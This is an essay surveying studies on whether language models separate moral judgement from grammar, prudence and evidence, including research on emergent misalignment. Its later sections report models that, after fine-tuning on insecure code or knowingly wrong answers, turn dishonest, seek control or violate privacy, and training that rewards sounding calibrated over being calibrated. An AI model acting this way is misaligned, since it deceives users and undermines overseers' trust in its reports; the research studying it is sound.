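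Small changes to the story, such as a different day or a deleted sentence, altered 7.5% of verdicts, about as many as asking the original question again. Telling the story from a different point of view altered 24.3%. Asking for the explanation before the verdict altered 22.8%, and moving the instructions to another part of the prompt altered 22.5%, though neither changes the story.

In one dilemma, a man questions his girlfriend's decision to drink tea, because caffeine makes her anxious. Three of the four models blamed nobody, but three blamed the man when he ended his story by saying he didn't think he had done anything wrong.

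The change in point of view may exaggerate the instability, because it also removed the forum's vocabulary and altered the question the models had to answer. The study also contains no questions about trains or evidence. Verdicts that blamed nobody changed more than three times as often as verdicts that blamed only the other person, and verdicts changed most on dilemmas where the models' answers had already varied when they were asked repeatedly, so perhaps any sufficiently unclear question would produce the same pattern.

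*Deontological Keyword Bias* (Park, Lee and Choi, 2025) shows that the word "should" can mislead a model about what kind of claim it is reading. People and GPT-4o rated how strongly sentences about everyday situations expressed an obligation, from 0 to 5. Adding a word such as "must" or "should" raised the average human rating from 1.90 to 3.33, and GPT-4o's from 0.10 to 4.90. "You should have an umbrella when it rains" is ordinarily advice about staying dry, but a model with this bias would read it as a duty.

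Part of the effect may come from the wording of the question. The main prompt asked whether a sentence was "deontic", a term for language about obligation and permission, and a linguist might well say yes to any sentence with "must" in it. However, the bias persisted when Park and colleagues asked whether the sentence mandated compliance in all cases, which umbrella advice doesn't. Park and colleagues measured how models classify a "should", not whether they can tell when one is correct, so a model that mislabels the umbrella advice may still judge correctly whether the advice is right.

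### Good deeds and good sentences

Grammar is a cleaner test because its standard of correctness has nothing to do with morality. In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) described 17 actions, from donating a kidney to selling counterfeit cancer drugs, and wrote each description in four versions with increasingly bad grammar. People rated the sentences separately for grammar and morality. The two sets of ratings were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.05.

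Morality affected several models' ratings of grammar. The correlation between morality and grammar ratings was 0.46 for Qwen2.5 7B and 0.40 for Gemma 3 27B. Qwen gave "I abandoned my children at a rest stop because they were being difficult" an average grammar rating of −3.77, on a scale from −10 to 10, although the sentence contains no mistakes. Bad grammar hardly affected these models' moral ratings. Sentence rarity doesn't seem to explain the effect, because Qwen's ratings still showed a correlation of 0.40 on sentences matched for how predictable they were to the model.

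The closed models in the study, including versions of GPT-5.4, did not show this effect for grammar, but some showed one for price. To test price, Cho and colleagues added an irrelevant object to each sentence, such as a cheap or expensive watch, and asked the models to rate the sentence's economic value. GPT-5.4 nano's ratings correlated with morality at 0.46. This is weaker evidence, because the question could reasonably be taken to mean the value of the kidney.

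So at least some models fail to keep a plain standard of correctness apart from moral value. Learning from human text doesn't make this failure unavoidable, since other models trained on such text avoid it for grammar. Cho and colleagues also report repairing the confusion by altering the internal activity associated with morality. If the models had only one notion of goodness, that repair should have damaged their judgements of grammar.

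*Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026) comes closest to comparing different kinds of "should" inside a model. The researchers wrote pairs of phrases that differ by a few words. One pair contrasts mocking a crying child with comforting one, and another contrasts trusting a surprising statistic with verifying it before citing it. Other pairs concern prudence, manners and taste. Five people who did not know the intended categories rated the phrases, and the researchers kept 227 pairs on which the raters largely agreed.

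They then studied attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier words to later ones, in 14 models with up to 14 billion parameters. They ran each model on the worse phrase while copying in one head's output from the model's run on the better phrase, and measured how far the answer moved from words like "wrong" towards words like "right". They had already used a separate set of moral phrases to pick out the ten heads in each model that seemed most specialised for morality. On the new pairs, those heads contributed about the same share of the total effect for moral phrases as for phrases about the other norms. The ratio of the two shares was 1.00 when the prompt contained the word "morally" and 0.90 when it did not. Removing the ten heads reduced the models' preference for the better phrase by a fifth to a quarter, for both moral and other phrases.

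The models nevertheless distinguished the standards. When Liga and colleagues asked them to complete "… is a matter of", the models gave the highest probability to the human raters' chosen standard in 81% to 92% of cases. In seven of the eight smaller models, removing the internal direction associated with moral words weakened moral verdicts by 2% to 11%, and other verdicts by less or not at all. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) also reports that several moral concepts have a component in common, and that non-moral concepts matched to them share it to a lesser degree.

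These models seem to use the same components to judge something good or bad, whatever the standard, and to hold separate information about which standard applies, so they needn't confuse one standard with another. But the study's phrases about evidence concern conduct, such as checking a statistic, rather than what to believe, and its prudential phrases don't state a goal. The study therefore doesn't show how the models handle instrumental and epistemic claims as such.

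### What a matched test would need

A proper comparison would apply the same changes to instrumental, epistemic and moral questions. Researchers could ask how Ana should travel to arrive by ten, whether she should believe the station board, and whether she should join the protest. They could then vary her purpose, the narrator's politics, the point of view and the order of the instructions, and count how often each answer changed.

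The questions would have to be equally unsettled at the start. If a model always says that a train with a 90% record beats a bus with a 60% record, its answer may stay the same when the question is reworded just because the question is easy. Closer options would help, such as Ben's choice between a car worth £65 to him and a train worth £60. That question has a correct answer, but a model's answers to it might vary as much as its answers about the man and the tea.

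Researchers would also have to make sure that the moral change did not alter the correct answer. A robber usually wants to avoid cameras as well as arrive on time, and the station has more cameras than the road. Researchers would need to state in the question that only arriving by ten matters.

In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, the philosopher Seth Lazar describes a study of requests for help in getting around unjust or absurd rules. He reports that the GPT models refused at nearly the same high rate whether or not the rule deserved obedience, while Claude and Gemini were better at telling the difference. A refusal doesn't show whether the model thinks a method would work, and a model that refuses may know exactly which one would. Researchers could test that knowledge by asking it to compare two methods that someone else has proposed.

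Tests of moral judgement should measure how much models' answers change rather than how many are right. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 evaluations of models' moral competence and found that 52 compared the answers with a reference standard, even though reasonable people disagree about many of the questions.

The most demanding version of the test would change the model's values by training. Developers could take two copies of a model, train one on arguments for animal rights and the other on arguments against, and give both the same questions. Their answers should differ on eating meat but not on trains. The most useful questions would fall between these, such as how strongly a cow's behaviour suggests that it is afraid. If the copies disagreed about that, their values would have affected how they read the evidence.

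### Emergent misalignment

Researchers have run a similar experiment in the opposite direction, training models on errors to see how this affects their values. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write computer code with security holes. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes how the models then gave toxic responses to general questions unrelated to code, an effect now known as emergent misalignment. Training on secure code did not produce the effect, and neither did training on insecure code that the data presented as educational.

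Training on wrong advice has a similar effect. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that a version of OLMo 3 7B gave aligned answers to test questions more than 95% of the time. After training on wrong advice about cars, careers or education, models gave misaligned answers more than 40% of the time, including on some questions about everyday relationships.

Insecure code and bad advice can hurt people, so these results might show only that training on harm leads to more harm. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) instead trained Qwen3.6-27B on harmless wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport, sorted into five levels of wrongness. The mildest trivia errors might put the Eiffel Tower in Madrid, while the most extreme might have it floating in the Gulf of Mexico. The model gave misaligned answers to 4% of unrelated questions after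 training on mildly wrong mathematics, and to more than 60% after training on the most extreme errors in mathematics. Training on correct answers had no such effect.

The model's knowledge deteriorated much less than its behaviour. Its scores on general tests fell only slightly. It generated wrong answers to questions about the subject of its training, but when it had to choose between a right and a wrong answer, it still gave the right one a higher probability. This fits the prediction that judgements of correctness can stay the same while values change, at least for facts the model had already learned.

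In a further experiment, Villegas-Suarez and colleagues trained the model on one false fact at a time, using two kinds of answers. They generated the first kind by telling a model to assert the falsehood and never admit that it was false, and the second by describing a world in which it was true. They removed these instructions before training, and an automatic safety filter flagged at most 2.2% of any set of answers. The model asserted the false fact after either kind of training, but for 11 of the 12 facts it became less misaligned when trained on the second kind. Among models trained on the first kind, those whose internal activity still favoured the truth more strongly were more misaligned, with a correlation of 0.96 on one set of questions and 0.77 on another.

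### Is error linked to bad values?

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues think that a model's values are damaged when it asserts what it does not believe, rather than by error itself. If error were the cause, the same false claim should do about the same damage however the model came to assert it. In a person, we would call asserting what one does not believe lying, which is a moral failing as well as a departure from the truth. On their account, the experiments link dishonesty with other bad conduct, which is much less surprising than a link between honest mistakes and bad conduct.

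Their evidence for this has a weak point. In the second experiment, the most misaligned models were those whose internal activity most clearly favoured the truth. In the first, training on wilder errors made the models more misaligned, even though it made true and false answers harder to tell apart by a similar internal measure. The multiple-choice answer probabilities in that experiment fit the researchers' explanation, but the internal measure doesn't.

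Models learn by predicting what people write, which suggests another explanation. Someone who competently writes insecure code without mentioning the danger probably means harm, so a model trained on that code may write as such a person would. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) tests this idea using a pattern of activity that exists before fine-tuning and seems to represent the kind of author the model is imitating. Blocking the pattern during fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, and adding it to a model without that fine-tuning produced misalignment of up to 45.4%.

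This explanation accounts for the educational code, which is just as faulty but has a well-meaning author. It also doesn't require a link between standards of correctness and values. The model would instead have learned from people that those who knowingly give wrong answers often have bad intentions.

Popular mistakes could help separate the two explanations. Many people have sincerely written that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon, a claim that a well-informed model strongly disbelieves. If asserting what it disbelieves misaligns a model, training on such myths should misalign it. If the misalignment instead comes from the model's conclusions about the author, this training should do little harm, since the author is merely mistaken.

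*Re-Emergent Misalignment* offers a third account, that narrow fine-tuning erodes a model's earlier safety training. Erosion may well contribute, but fine-tuning alone can't be the cause, because fine-tuning on correct answers or educational code didn't have the same effect. Training may also mix up the standards themselves, because it adjusts the same weights whether an answer is wrong about facts, morals or taste. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that researchers have produced emergent misalignment with data about aesthetic preferences, which are neither false nor immoral. That fits the mixing explanation better than the one about lying. The author explanation could cover this result too, if odd tastes suggest an odd author, but an explanation that can be extended so easily is hard to test.

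Researchers also disagree about whether there is a single mechanism inside the model to explain. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) finds that three of the five most important attention heads are in the same places in every misaligned version of a model. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports that taking a direction associated with misalignment from a model trained on insecure code, and removing it from a copy trained on bad medical advice, made the copy more misaligned. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* finds that models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while those trained on wrong advice tend to recommend harmful things. We would not expect such specific results from a general link between error and badness.

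### Standards that developers teach as values

Developers also shape models' values on purpose, partly through written documents about how a model should behave. Lazar says Anthropic replaced an early "constitution" for its Claude models with a far longer document that now underpins their behaviour. He thinks Anthropic relies more on open-ended moral reasoning and OpenAI more on rules. He blames OpenAI's published specification for the GPT models' deference to bad rules. In his view, no list of rules could cover every situation an AI agent will face, so these documents have to be more like a guide to life.

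Suppose a document of this kind asks a model to be honest, to be calibrated and to seek the truth. Only calibration is a standard for the model's credences. Honesty concerns what the model says, and a model that falsely reassures a frightened user may not have changed its view of the evidence. Seeking the truth concerns which questions the model investigates.

Teaching a model to value calibration doesn't make calibration itself a matter of values. Someone can care a great deal about punctuality and still be late, because lateness depends on the clock. Likewise, a model trained to value calibration can still be badly calibrated. Even an expressivist, who thinks that calling a belief justified expresses approval, can accept that.

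Training might, however, teach the model to value sounding modest instead of being calibrated. Raters can tell from a single answer whether it sounds suitably modest, but not whether the model is calibrated. If they reward modest-sounding answers, the model may learn to say that it is "about 80% sure" whatever its evidence. Researchers could detect this by checking whether about 80% of those claims are true, but not by asking the model whether it values calibration.

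Training may also make the standard apply to the model. Hofweber and colleagues hold that truth becomes the standard for a model's internal states only when its training rewards truth. People need some training too. Hannon and Woodard think that communities train their members to value following the evidence for its own sake, and nobody concludes from this that the evidence depends on their upbringing.

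The greater worry is that a model that learns a standard as part of a character may lose both together. When Villegas-Suarez and colleagues trained models on wrong answers, the traits that increased most were dishonesty, overconfidence and Machiavellianism. Overconfidence, which is a failure to respect the evidence, thus increased along with two moral faults.

A trained character may also fail to extend to unfamiliar subjects. Lazar and his colleagues had models choose between statements, improved one of the statements in seven steps, and checked whether the models chose it more often as it improved. The best models scored between 70% and 80% for coherence, and they did better on subjects close to their training in good behaviour. Lazar suggests, but has not yet tested, that on other subjects the trained character gives way to the mix of characters in the pre-trained model. A model might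 then weigh evidence carefully when asked about a medicine but carelessly when asked about a train.
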